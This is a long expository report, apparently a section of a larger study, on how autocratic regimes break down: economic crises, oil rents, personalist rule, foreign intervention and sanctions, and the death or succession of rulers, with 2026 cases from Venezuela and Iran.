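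The Asian financial crisis of 1997–1998 shows how a shock can divide a ruler's supporters. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky compared Indonesia, where President Suharto fell after more than 30 years in power, with Malaysia, where the ruling coalition held on until 2018. Both governments had to choose between letting capital move freely across their borders, which required high interest rates, and restricting it so that they could spend and lend more. Suharto depended both on business owners who could move their money abroad and on others who could not, and any policy that saved one group hurt the other. He switched between policies until both groups lost confidence in him. Malaysia's government relied mainly on Malay voters and Malay-owned firms, which could all accept capital controls, and it imposed them in September 1998. Two cases can't prove the theory, but they show why the size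 of a shock is a poor predictor of its political effects.

### When rulers use a crisis themselves

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a crisis can lead rulers to democratise voluntarily, because sharing power is better than losing everything in a revolution. Zambia seems to fit this pattern. After years of economic decline, Kenneth Kaunda, who had been president since independence in 1964, legalised opposition parties and lost the 1991 election.

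Djuve found that economic crises since 1789 made incumbent-led regime changes more likely overall, but not incumbent-led democratisation. Rulers more often used a crisis to restrict the opposition and gather power. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 during a deep recession and closed Congress in 1992 with the army's support. In *Economic crisis and regime transitions from within*, Djuve and Knutsen (2024) also link crises to changes from within that do not liberalise the regime.

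The 2018 working paper had found no clear link between weak growth and changes guided by incumbents. It put self-coups like Fujimori's in a separate category, which may explain the difference.

Fujimori attacked a democracy, so Peru is not an example of an autocracy falling. The finding still matters for autocracies, because in some of the breakdowns recorded during hard times, the ruler stayed in power and came out of the crisis stronger.

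### Oil and other rents

Rents are state income that does not depend on taxing the population's work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. A government that relies on taxes needs people to work, trade and report what they earn, which gives them something to withhold. Oil income depends instead on wells, a port and foreign buyers. It lets a government keep taxes low while still handing out jobs, subsidising bread and paying its soldiers well, so citizens have less to bargain with. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

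Simple comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia has a lot of oil and an absolute monarchy, but the monarchy predates the oil industry. Something else, such as the country's history or its neighbours, may explain why it has not democratised. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that a country became less democratic as its resource wealth grew. They also judged that in 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources, the wealth had either helped democracy or made no difference.

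Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did so as late as 1949. Until the 1960s, seven Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, especially between 1973 and 1976, as prices soared. Rulers could now collect the rents themselves, often through national oil companies whose accounts outsiders could not easily check. In Svolik's theory, allies tolerate a power grab if they cannot be sure it is happening, so hidden income is particularly useful to a ruler.

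The timing of democratisation fits this history. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, they did so at five times the rate. The result held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, as Haber and Menaldo had done, and when they set the dividing year anywhere from 1982 to 1990.

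Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison group. Suppose an oil state gains 3 points on a democracy scale over 30 years, while similar countries without oil gain 8. A researcher who looked only at the oil state would conclude that oil had done no harm.

Their criticism convincingly undermines the claim that oil has never mattered. It is less certain that nationalisation was the cause, because other things changed at about the same time. Democracy was spreading quickly in Latin America and then in Eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil, and great powers had strong reasons to protect friendly governments in the Persian Gulf.

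Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and autocratic regime survival*, reach a different conclusion about how oil helps autocracies survive. They separate breakdowns that lead to democracy from those that lead to another autocracy, and compare each country with itself over time. They find that as a country's oil income rises, its regime becomes less likely to fall to a rival autocratic group, but they do not find that it becomes less likely to democratise. They also find that dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their armed forces, which may deter coups.

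This conflicts with Andersen and Ross's result on democratisation, perhaps partly because of the period covered. The regime data begin in 1946, so an average over all years would include decades when foreign companies took most of the oil rents. In both accounts, oil has helped autocracies survive. If Wright and colleagues are right, a researcher who studied only democratisation would miss the main way oil helps them, much as Przeworski's team may have missed the effect of crises.

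Rents also leave a ruler dependent on prices set abroad. If the oil price halves, a government that gets 20 of its 100 in yearly revenue from oil and the rest from taxes loses 10, while one that gets 80 from oil loses 40. The second government will also find it harder to replace the money, because rulers who live on rents have had little reason to build a working tax system. Sanctions or the loss of foreign aid can cause a similar shortfall.

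Algeria's rulers depended heavily on oil and gas when prices collapsed in 1986. Two years later, after cuts and shortages, riots broke out in several cities, and in 1989 the government allowed rival parties. The army cancelled the elections in January 1992, when an Islamist party was about to win them.

But Algeria was unusual. The most oil-dependent countries had more protests during the price slump of the 1980s, yet their regimes did not fall noticeably more often. Krishnarajan finds that since 1875 resource income has generally helped autocrats survive economic crises, by giving them a steadier income, more capacity for repression and better access to foreign loans. That makes sense when the crisis starts outside the oil sector, such as with a failed harvest or a banking collapse. When the oil price itself falls, oil income is no longer steady, and survival depends more on whether the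 ruler saved during the boom and can still borrow. By 1991 the Soviet government still had oil, but it had no savings and could not find willing lenders.

### Slower growth under one-man rule

Rulers can also reduce their own revenue by how they govern. An investor who builds a factory needs some assurance that the ruler won't take it, and a strongman who has weakened the party, the courts and the legislature can't credibly give one. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a working paper revised in January 2026, tests whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than those whose institutions limit the ruler. In the simple averages for 1961 to 2010, democracies grew by 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.3% and personalist ones by 1.4%. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

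These averages mix very different countries, so Blattman and colleagues estimated a model for up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010:

log income = *a* × autocracy + *p* × personalist autocracy + income in the previous four years + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all countries. The model includes past income because regimes often change during a slump. Since every personalist regime also counts as an autocracy, *p* measures the gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies.

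Blattman and colleagues tested six measures of personalism. Income was about 1% lower in the first year after a change to personalist rule when they measured how far the ruler had consolidated power, and about 0.9% lower when they counted the institutions that can veto a policy. The other four measures showed no statistically clear penalty, and three of those estimates were slightly positive. The researchers emphasise that whenever autocracies did worse than democracies in these results, only the personalist ones accounted for the difference.

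The six measures often classify different regimes as personalist, so they may be measuring different things. With the categories of Geddes and colleagues, the penalty is about 0.6% and could be due to chance, although it is larger and usually statistically significant with other sources of income data. The explanation also changes with the measure. Private investment was lower where the ruler had consolidated power, but where few institutions had a veto, the clearest differences were lower school enrolment and higher child mortality. Gehlbach argues in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2025) that what matters is whether a government can make promises people believe. His argument applies to investors the same problem that Boix and Svolik described between rulers and their allies.

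Cause and effect may also run the other way. If rulers use crises to concentrate power, as Djuve found, a slump can produce a strongman who then gets blamed for it. Controlling for past income helps, but it can't rule this out if the ruler acted because people expected the economy to get worse.

Slow growth probably explains little of why personalist regimes end so much sooner than dominant-party regimes. By Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's estimates for the period since 1946, one percentage point less growth would raise a regime's yearly risk of breakdown from 5% to only about 5.2%. Even after 50 years at the slower rate, the resulting lower income would leave the risk below 6%.

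## The view that outside powers decide

Autocrats get much of their money from abroad, as aid, loans or payments for oil, and sometimes foreign soldiers keep them in office. When officers in Gabon overthrew President Léon M'ba in February 1964, French troops put him back in power within days. Some scholars conclude that foreign governments decide whether many autocracies survive.

*Persistent Failure* (2020) discusses an early definition of intervention by the political scientist James Rosenau. He applied the word to any sharp break with a state's usual conduct abroad that aims to change or preserve political authority in another society. A foreign government that wants to end an autocracy can invade and replace it, seize or kill the ruler and leave everyone else in place, or impose sanctions and cut aid. A patron, meaning a foreign government that protects the regime, can do as much damage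 by withdrawing its protection.

### How often outsiders are the direct cause

Since 1946, invasion has rarely ended an autocratic regime on its own. Geddes and colleagues attribute three of the 226 breakdowns in their data, about 1%, to foreign occupation. These were in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. They treat cases in which foreign troops joined domestic opponents separately. Uganda in 1979 fits that description, since Tanzania's army and Ugandan exiles drove out Idi Amin together. Geddes and colleagues also find that insurgents, crowds or invaders remove military strongmen like Amin more often than they remove military regimes or civilian dictators.

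Foreign powers also rarely remove a ruler by force. In Svolik's count, foreign intervention accounts for 16 of 303 forced exits, or about 5%, and some of those 16 rulers fell in full-scale invasions.

Outside powers look far more important in data going back to 1789. Djuve and colleagues rank both interstate war and foreign intervention above uprisings as principal causes of breakdown. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig attribute roughly half of all breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions together, and only 5% to popular revolts, in *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* But their data include democracies and colonies, and breakdowns caused by interstate war cluster around the Napoleonic Wars and the end of the Second World War. An autocrat today faces much less risk of conquest than those figures suggest.

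Neither dataset has a category for sanctions or the loss of a patron, so these cannot be recorded as the direct cause. In Ethiopia, Mengistu Haile Mariam lost his Soviet arms supplies before insurgents took the capital in May 1991, but a coder who has to name one route will name the insurgency. Foreign pressure can also be hard to distinguish from local choice. In November 1918, an assembly in Montenegro voted to join the new kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes while Serbian and Allied troops occupied the country. Djuve and colleagues coded this as a guided change and noted that others would call it a foreign intervention.

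Successful protection is even harder to count because it leaves no event to record. In the earlier example, the ruler's allies received 6 for loyalty, while a coup with an even chance of success was worth 10 to them, so they would rebel. Suppose a patron might reverse a successful coup, as France did in Gabon. If the allies think the chance of reversal is above 40%, the coup is worth less than 6 to them and they stay loyal, so the patron never has to send troops. If the patron later drops the guarantee, the allies rebel, and the coder records a coup without recording the patron's role.

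### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Soviet Union gave its Eastern European allies a guarantee of this kind and acted on it repeatedly. Soviet troops helped put down the East German revolt of 1953 and crushed the Hungarian one of 1956. In 1968 they led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, where the communist leaders had begun to liberalise. Leonid Brezhnev justified the invasion by declaring that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries. The guarantee therefore protected hard-liners against reformers in their own party as well as against popular revolts.

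Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew the threat of Soviet intervention in Eastern Europe in stages. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced that 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave the region. In July 1989 he ruled out using force against allies. Most of the troops were still there, including more than 300,000 in East Germany, but people gradually stopped expecting them to intervene.

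The first test came in Poland, where the Solidarity movement won almost every seat it could contest in the election of 4 June 1989. Moscow accepted the result, and in August a non-communist became prime minister. Hungary's parliament ended the communist party's monopoly in October. East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November, and the next day Todor Zhivkov's colleagues removed him as Bulgaria's leader after 35 years. Czechoslovakia's party leadership resigned on 24 November, a week after police beat student demonstrators in Prague. On 25 December Romanian soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu. In less than seven months, regimes that had lasted about 40 years had fallen or begun to give way.

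East Germany is the cleanest comparison, because the same regime faced mass protest in 1953 and 1989 with a Soviet army in the country both times. The regime survived in 1953, when Soviet troops put down the protests, but collapsed in 1989 after they did not intervene. The comparison isn't perfect, since by 1989 the country was also deep in debt and its citizens were leaving through Hungary. Romania fits the view less well. Soviet troops had left in 1958 and Ceaușescu had kept his distance from Moscow, so he had little Soviet protection to lose. He fell last, after more killing than anywhere else in the bloc, and his neighbours' example probably mattered more than anything Gorbachev did.

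Afghanistan shows that a patron's supplies can matter more than its troops. Soviet forces left in February 1989, and many foreign observers expected President Najibullah to fall within months. He stayed in power for three years with Soviet weapons, food and fuel. Those deliveries stopped at the start of 1992, and he lost power in April. Syria's Bashar al-Assad also depended on Russia and Iran, and fell in 2024 when they did not rescue him again.

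The effects of the Soviet retreat reached well beyond communist countries. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2016) argues that the end of Cold War rivalry led indirectly to transitions in military and one-party dictatorships that had used that rivalry to win support. A ruler who could no longer threaten to join the other side had less leverage over a patron. In Geddes and colleagues' data, the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War. That is a much larger effect than the three occupations suggest, though debt crises and protests in the same years account for some of it.

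### Which regimes sanctions and aid cuts destabilise

Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright argue in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) that the effect of sanctions depends on how a ruler pays supporters. Personalist rulers and monarchs rely heavily on aid and taxes on trade, which foreigners can reduce. Ruling parties and juntas usually have better tax administrations, so they can raise money at home and shift it towards their supporters and the police.

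A study using data from 1960 to 1997 found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose office, through both coups and orderly changes of leader. Sanctions had little effect on rulers in single-party and military regimes. These results concern rulers, not regimes, but in personalist regimes the two face roughly the same risk of falling.

The finding seems to conflict with the suggestion by Geddes and colleagues that cutting aid might push a junta or a ruling party towards democracy, but probably not a strongman. But the two claims concern different outcomes, because a strongman who runs out of money may well be replaced by another autocrat. A government that cuts aid in the hope of democracy should therefore not measure its success by how many rulers fall.

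The effects of sanctions are hard to estimate because foreign governments choose which rulers to sanction. Autocracies are prime targets, as von Soest (2023) notes in *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, but not all of them are sanctioned. Suppose sanctions have no effect, but governments impose them only on rulers already in trouble, who have a 10% chance of falling each year, compared with 5% for the rest. Sanctions would then appear to double the risk. Selection can also hide a real effect. If weak rulers give in as soon as they are threatened with sanctions, only secure rulers will face them, and sanctions will look useless even though the threat works.

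Escribà-Folch and Wright address this by estimating two linked models, one for whether a ruler faces sanctions and the other for how long the ruler survives. The link allows for unmeasured influences on both, such as a foreign embassy's private knowledge of a plot. The method works well only if something makes sanctions more likely without otherwise affecting the ruler's survival, which is hard to find. Their data also end in 1997. Governments have since moved towards freezing the assets of named officials and companies, so the results may not carry over to current sanctions.

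### Whether pressure splits the inner circle or unites it

Scholars who think the inner circle matters most interpret this evidence differently. They think that foreign pressure brings down an autocracy only if it leads some insiders to believe they would do better without the ruler, and that pressure that threatens all insiders together makes the ruler safer.

In the previous section's example, the allies accepted a smaller share, 4.5, because the shortage had also cut the value of a coup to 3.75. Suppose sanctions cause the shortage. If the foreign government promises to lift them as soon as the ruler goes, a coup is worth 5 again and the allies rebel. If it threatens to prosecute everyone who served the ruler, a coup is worth very little. The same sanctions can encourage or discourage a coup, depending on what the allies expect to happen afterwards.

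Sanctions on Iraq and Panama caused hardship but did not by themselves remove either country's ruler. Saddam Hussein stayed in power through more than 12 years of near-total sanctions, while most Iraqis came to depend on food rations from his government. In Panama, American sanctions in 1988 left Manuel Noriega's government short of cash. Some of his officers tried to overthrow him that March, and others held him for several hours in October 1989 before loyal troops rescued him. The pressure may have helped to split the officer corps, but Noriega stayed in power until the United States invaded that December.

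An external threat can also give a ruler an excuse to crush opponents. When Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, Fidel Castro's police arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents, including many whom the invaders had counted on for help. Levitsky and Way describe the same effect over a longer period in revolutionary regimes. But the regime has to survive the threat. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of the capital within weeks of invading.

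The inner-circle reading is persuasive for sanctions, which work only if someone inside the country acts on them. It fails for invasion, since American troops took Baghdad in 2003 without waiting for Saddam's lieutenants to turn on him. It also explains only part of what happened in 1989, because the loss of Soviet protection encouraged voters and demonstrators as well as rivals in the politburo.

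### Whether imposed regime change brings democracy

Outside powers can end a regime more easily than they can choose what replaces it. Downes and Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* examines 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. It counts the removal of a leader as well as the replacement of a whole political system, so its definition is wider than this report's definition of autocratic breakdown. A 2013 summary, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the affected states on average made little democratic progress compared with similar states that outsiders left alone. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies, and American interventions did no better than those by other democracies.

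They compare targets with similar states because interveners do not choose their targets at random. Suppose that 10% of poor states and 50% of rich ones become democracies within ten years, whether or not anyone intervenes. If nine in ten interventions take place in poor states, 14% of the targets will democratise. If the other states are half rich and half poor, 30% of them will. Intervention would look harmful even though it had no effect. Comparing poor targets only with other poor states removes this error, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. For example, an invader may choose a country because its opposition is well organised or because its government is already collapsing.

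Downes and Monten find that the results of intervention depend on what the intervener does and where. Outsiders who remove a leader but leave the political institutions intact are the least likely to bring democracy. The leaders they install often have little support at home and do not want to risk a fair election. After the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, the Shah and Augusto Pinochet ruled as dictators.

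Interveners do better when they build new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, but only where conditions already favour democracy. These conditions are a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some earlier experience of representative government. Japan and West Germany after 1945 had industrial economies and little ethnic division. Poor, divided states are easier to invade, and so more tempting targets, but they are the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, Freedom House, which rates political freedom, scored the country as barely more democratic than it had been under Saddam.

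Civil war often follows foreign-imposed regime change. An essay in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* reports that more than 40% of states that undergo it have a civil war within the next ten years. Sometimes the violence is part of removing the old regime. After Romania's army drove out Hungary's communist government in 1919, the forces of its successor, Miklós Horthy, killed roughly 5,000 people in a campaign against suspected communists. The 40% figure alone doesn't show how much of the violence the interveners caused, because weak states are prone to civil war anyway.

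### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Years of American sanctions on Venezuelan oil had not removed him from power. The United States did not occupy Venezuela, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president.

Rodríguez was still governing in early December. On 29 October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). She argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the transition. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) adds that she ruled out a vote in the short term. In November she told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked about running, according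 to Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026). She again gave no date when she appealed for calm on 7 December after a disturbance at a Mass in Guanare, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Acting President Urges Calm* (2026).

Under the definition used here, the regime has not ended. A coup does not end a regime if the successor comes from the ruler's inner circle, and the same is true when foreigners remove the ruler. Rodríguez belonged to Maduro's inner circle, and the movement that Hugo Chávez brought to power in 1999 still holds the presidency.

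The best argument against that verdict is that Washington may now be making Venezuela's policy. A regime is defined partly by who influences its decisions, so if American officials were choosing the country's major policies, a coder could reasonably say that the rules had changed in January. CNN Chile's *Elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that Rodríguez's promise came amid opposition demands and a roadmap promoted by Washington. But a government can yield to a foreign power without losing control of the state, as Eastern Europe's communists did for decades. Rodríguez has so far kept control of the election date, the decision that matters most to her own survival.

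So far the case fits Downes and Monten's finding about removing a leader and leaving the institutions intact. But only eleven months have passed, and Venezuela had four decades of competitive elections before Chávez, an advantage most targets lack. If an opposition candidate wins a competitive vote and takes office, the rules of Geddes and colleagues would date the regime's end to election day and classify it as an election loss, so the American raid would not appear in the count.

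## Whether a ruler's death ends the regime

Maduro's colleagues kept control of Venezuela after he disappeared overnight. Regimes usually survive a ruler's death too, and death is the most common way for the longest-serving rulers to leave office. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders who held power in non-monarchic autocracies between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to protests and 10% to coups. Half of the personalist rulers who had lasted that long and were at least 65 died in office.

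An autocrat's death in office often causes alarm beforehand but changes little. Islam Karimov had ruled Uzbekistan since independence in 1991, and rumours that he was gravely ill set off weeks of speculation about the country's future. He died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but insiders chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime survived.

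### What followed 79 natural deaths

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* The regime was still in power the following year in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Coups occurred in the same year as 6% of the deaths and 32% of the other exits.

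Even the regimes that fell seldom gave way to democracy. Of the 79 regimes, 87% survived to the following year and about ten fell. Another autocracy replaced 70% of those that fell, so about three gave way to democracy.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by looking at who is left when the ruler dies. Unlike a coup or a revolt, a natural death is not a sign that powerful people or large crowds wanted change. The ministers and generals who survive the ruler mostly chose to support him. They could lose their positions if they fought over the succession, so they have good reason to agree on someone quickly.

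The earlier example of the ruler's allies shows when this reasoning works. Suppose each leading insider keeps benefits worth 6 under any agreed successor, while fighting for the top job yields 20 for the winner and nothing for the losers. With five equally strong contenders, fighting is worth 4 on average, so they all prefer to agree. With only two, it is worth 10, so they will fight unless they see more than a 40% chance that doing so will bring down the regime. Agreement is easiest when power is spread among many insiders, or when they all fear that a split would end the regime.

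Comparing a ruler's death with other ways of losing power makes death look safer for the regime than it is. A revolt that drives out a ruler often ends the regime too, so the low survival rate after revolts is partly a matter of definition. To tell whether a ruler's death endangers a regime, we need to compare it with what would have happened if the ruler had lived.

Regimes fail at an average rate of just under 5% a year, so about 23% would fall over any five years, almost the same as the 24% that fell within five years of a ruler's death. But the rulers who died in office had governed for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, and many of their regimes were probably sturdier than average. A regime with a 3% annual risk of failure has only a 14% chance of falling within five years. A ruler's natural death may therefore noticeably raise the risk of collapse,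 even though most regimes survive it.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that highly personalised dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military institution, collapsed after 22% of rulers' deaths, compared with 6% for institutionalised ones. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk of collapse. If both percentages cover the same 79 deaths and the year after each, they represent about eight collapses in the first group and two or three in the second, so a few cases could change the ratio considerably.

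Two well-known collapses after a ruler's death happened in Guinea. Soldiers seized power within days of Sékou Touré's death in 1984, and their leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he died in December 2008. Junior officers took over within hours. In 2007, troops had obeyed Conté's order to fire on protesters. Their obedience kept him in office until he died but did not settle who would succeed him.

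Regimes survive the departure of an entrenched ruler much less often if we count every way of leaving office, not only death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that when a ruler of at least 20 years left office after the Cold War, the same regime was in power a year later in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%. Democracy followed 48% of the time after shorter-serving rulers left, but only 8% of the time after the departure of personalist rulers aged 65 or over with 20 years in office. Repression tended to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler left, but it had often risen sharply towards the end of the ruler's time in office, so some of the easing may just be a return to normal.

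### What assassination attempts add

Rulers who die in office differ from other rulers in so many ways that comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of a death. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing countries where an assassination attempt killed the national leader with countries where the attempt failed. They collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which succeeded.

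Countries where someone tries to kill the ruler are probably less stable than others, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Luck often decides the outcome. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, and a bomb went off near the speaker's platform 13 minutes later. His survival had nothing to do with the strength of the Nazi regime. If luck decides which attempts succeed, later differences between countries where the ruler died and countries where the ruler survived should come from the death itself.

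Jones and Olken found that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. They found no comparable effect for elected leaders. The 59 assassinations they studied include those of elected leaders such as John F. Kennedy, so the result for autocrats rests on fewer than 59 cases. Part of the 13-point difference could also come from failed attempts making democracy less likely, since a ruler who survives one may use it as an excuse to arrest opponents.

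Jones and Olken's finding is consistent with the record of natural deaths because they measured how much a ruler's death changes the odds of democracy, while Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measured how often regimes survive one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of autocracies become democracies after a failed assassination attempt and 16% do after a successful one. Killing the ruler would then make democracy about five times as likely, but 84% of killings would not lead to it.

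An elderly ruler's colleagues may have spent years preparing for his death, while an assassin can remove a ruler in mid-career before anyone has agreed on a replacement. Assassinations are therefore better evidence of whether individual rulers matter, but natural deaths are more useful for predicting what will happen when an old ruler dies of natural causes. Neither kind of evidence gives much reason to expect democracy in any particular case.

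### Rulers whom everyone knows to be ill

The 79 cases also leave out rulers whose colleagues removed them because they were dying. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) argues that supporters stay loyal to a ruler because they expect future rewards, which a dead ruler cannot provide.

In their model, an established and healthy ruler keeps existing supporters, whereas a new ruler may replace them. Let *h* be the chance that the ruler lives to the next period and *c* the chance that a new ruler would keep a given supporter. A supporter who stays loyal keeps their place with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*, because they depend on the successor only if the ruler dies. One who defects keeps it with probability *c*, so the advantage of loyalty is *h*(1 − *c*).

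If a new ruler would keep one supporter in ten, loyalty to a healthy ruler improves a supporter's chance of keeping their position by 90 percentage points. That advantage falls to 45 points if the ruler has an even chance of dying, and to 9 if death is 90% likely. A rival then needs to offer very little to win the supporter over, so rulers have a strong reason to hide an illness, and to pay supporters more once they can no longer hide it.

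Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the idea on 1,473 leaders, using obituaries to identify those who had been ill in office. In the year they died of a chronic illness such as cancer, leaders were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose office to domestic opponents. For deaths from other natural causes, which supporters were less likely to foresee, the risk was about 2.5 times that of healthy leaders. The economy grew faster under chronically ill leaders, which counts against the explanation that sick leaders fall because they govern badly.

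The evidence is weaker for coups and revolts. A leader with a year to live faced roughly a 70% higher risk of these, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The sample also includes democracies, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count retirements as regular removals, so a leader who resigned because of illness could look like one whose supporters had abandoned him. But they also treat anyone killed during or after an overthrow as healthy, which probably hides some cases in which an ill leader was overthrown.

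The Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines have been cited as sick rulers whose supporters did not fight for them. Marcos's kidney disease was an open secret by the time he fell in 1986. The Shah is a less convincing example, because he hid his cancer so well that few of his generals can have known about it when they stopped defending him.

### The problem of the heir

Officials have less reason to wait for promotion if they doubt that the regime will last, and an ageing ruler with no heir gives them cause for doubt. The ruler could calm these fears by naming a successor, since an agreed heir lets officials expect their careers to continue.

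But an heir also gives discontented insiders someone to rally around, and the heir benefits if the ruler loses power early. Mao Zedong had his defence minister, Lin Biao, written into the party constitution as his successor in 1969. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, after what the party called a plot to kill Mao. In Iran, clerics chose Hussein-Ali Montazeri as Khomeini's successor in 1985, and Khomeini dismissed him in 1989 after Montazeri criticised the mass execution of prisoners.

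A ruler's choice of successor can also anger those who lose by it. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Many observers think part of Egypt's elite turned against Hosni Mubarak before the 2011 uprising because he planned for his son Gamal to succeed him.

A ruler who hands over power while alive takes a different risk, that his successor will turn on him. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as Kazakhstan's president in 2019 in favour of Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept the chairmanship of the Security Council. When mass protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his former intelligence chief. Karibayeva (2025), in *Ungrateful Successors*, assembled data on 1,272 authoritarian successions since 1946 and argues that this is part of a pattern in which chosen successors are most likely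 to turn on predecessors who stay active in politics, and do so when a crisis threatens their own legitimacy.

Rulers can reduce the danger by adopting a succession rule instead of picking a favourite. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that autocrats with established succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, since insiders who expect an orderly transfer have less reason to grab power first. Meng found that African countries whose constitutions specified the succession were more likely to change leaders peacefully. Both findings may arise partly because such rules are less risky for rulers who are already secure. Uzbekistan's insiders ignored their constitution and still managed a smooth transfer, so a written rule is not always necessary.

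Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and found that kings were less likely to lose their thrones under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. An eldest son will usually outlive the king, so he has less reason to seize the throne. Suppose the throne is worth 20 and a coup would succeed 60% of the time, so that attempting one is worth 12. If the heir is a brother of the king's own age, he has about an even chance of outliving the king, so waiting is worth only 10 and a coup is the better choice. For a son with a 90% chance of outliving the king, waiting is worth 18. The calculation ignores impatience, which has done serious harm to some royal families, but it explains why a son is usually a safer heir than a brother.

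In later work, Kokkonen and Sundell used the natural deaths of monarchs to test the effects of succession. The timing of these deaths had little to do with politics, so this approach has some of the strengths of comparing successful and failed assassinations. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less under primogeniture. This is some of the best evidence that a ruler's death is dangerous in itself and that a clear succession rule can reduce the danger.

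Hereditary succession has been harder to establish in republics than in monarchies. Jason Brownlee argued in 2007 that insiders accept a ruler's son mainly where the ruler came before the party and built it around himself. They then have no agreed way of choosing a leader, and they all at least know the son. Azerbaijan fits this account. Heydar Aliyev led the ruling party from its early days, and his son Ilham succeeded him in 2003. Where the party is older than the ruler, its officials already have a way to choose a leader from among themselves, and they have more to lose from a dynasty.

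### Iran after Ali Khamenei

On 28 February 2026, at the start of a war, an American and Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, who had led Iran for almost 37 years. Most of the assassins in Jones and Olken's study were not at war with the whole state, and the rulers in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's study died of natural causes, so neither study quite covers this case. By the risk factors in those studies, the regime had a serious weakness, because it had violently suppressed mass unrest only the month before. But it also had an established procedure for choosing a new leader. The constitution gives that choice to the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, which had replaced Khomeini within a day of his death in 1989.

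This time the Assembly took just over a week to choose a successor. It appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March with the backing of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force created to protect the regime, according to The Straits Times' *How the absence of Iran’s new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). Mina (2026), in *A Legitimate Regime In Iran?*, dates the announcement to 9 March and says official media presented the quick choice as proof that there had been no leadership vacuum.

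Mojtaba Khamenei was an awkward choice for a republic that had overthrown a hereditary monarchy. He lacked religious standing and had never held a government post, but he had helped run his father's office and had close ties with the Guards. Iran had no ruling party that could put forward its own candidate, which fits Brownlee's account. However, its clerical institutions were older than Ali Khamenei's rule, and the account does not fit that fact.

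The strike that killed Ali Khamenei also injured his son and successor, who had still not appeared in public by early December. For months it was unclear whether the son governed at all. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who had been making the decisions since the killing. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but fighting resumed in July, the week Iran finally buried Khamenei.

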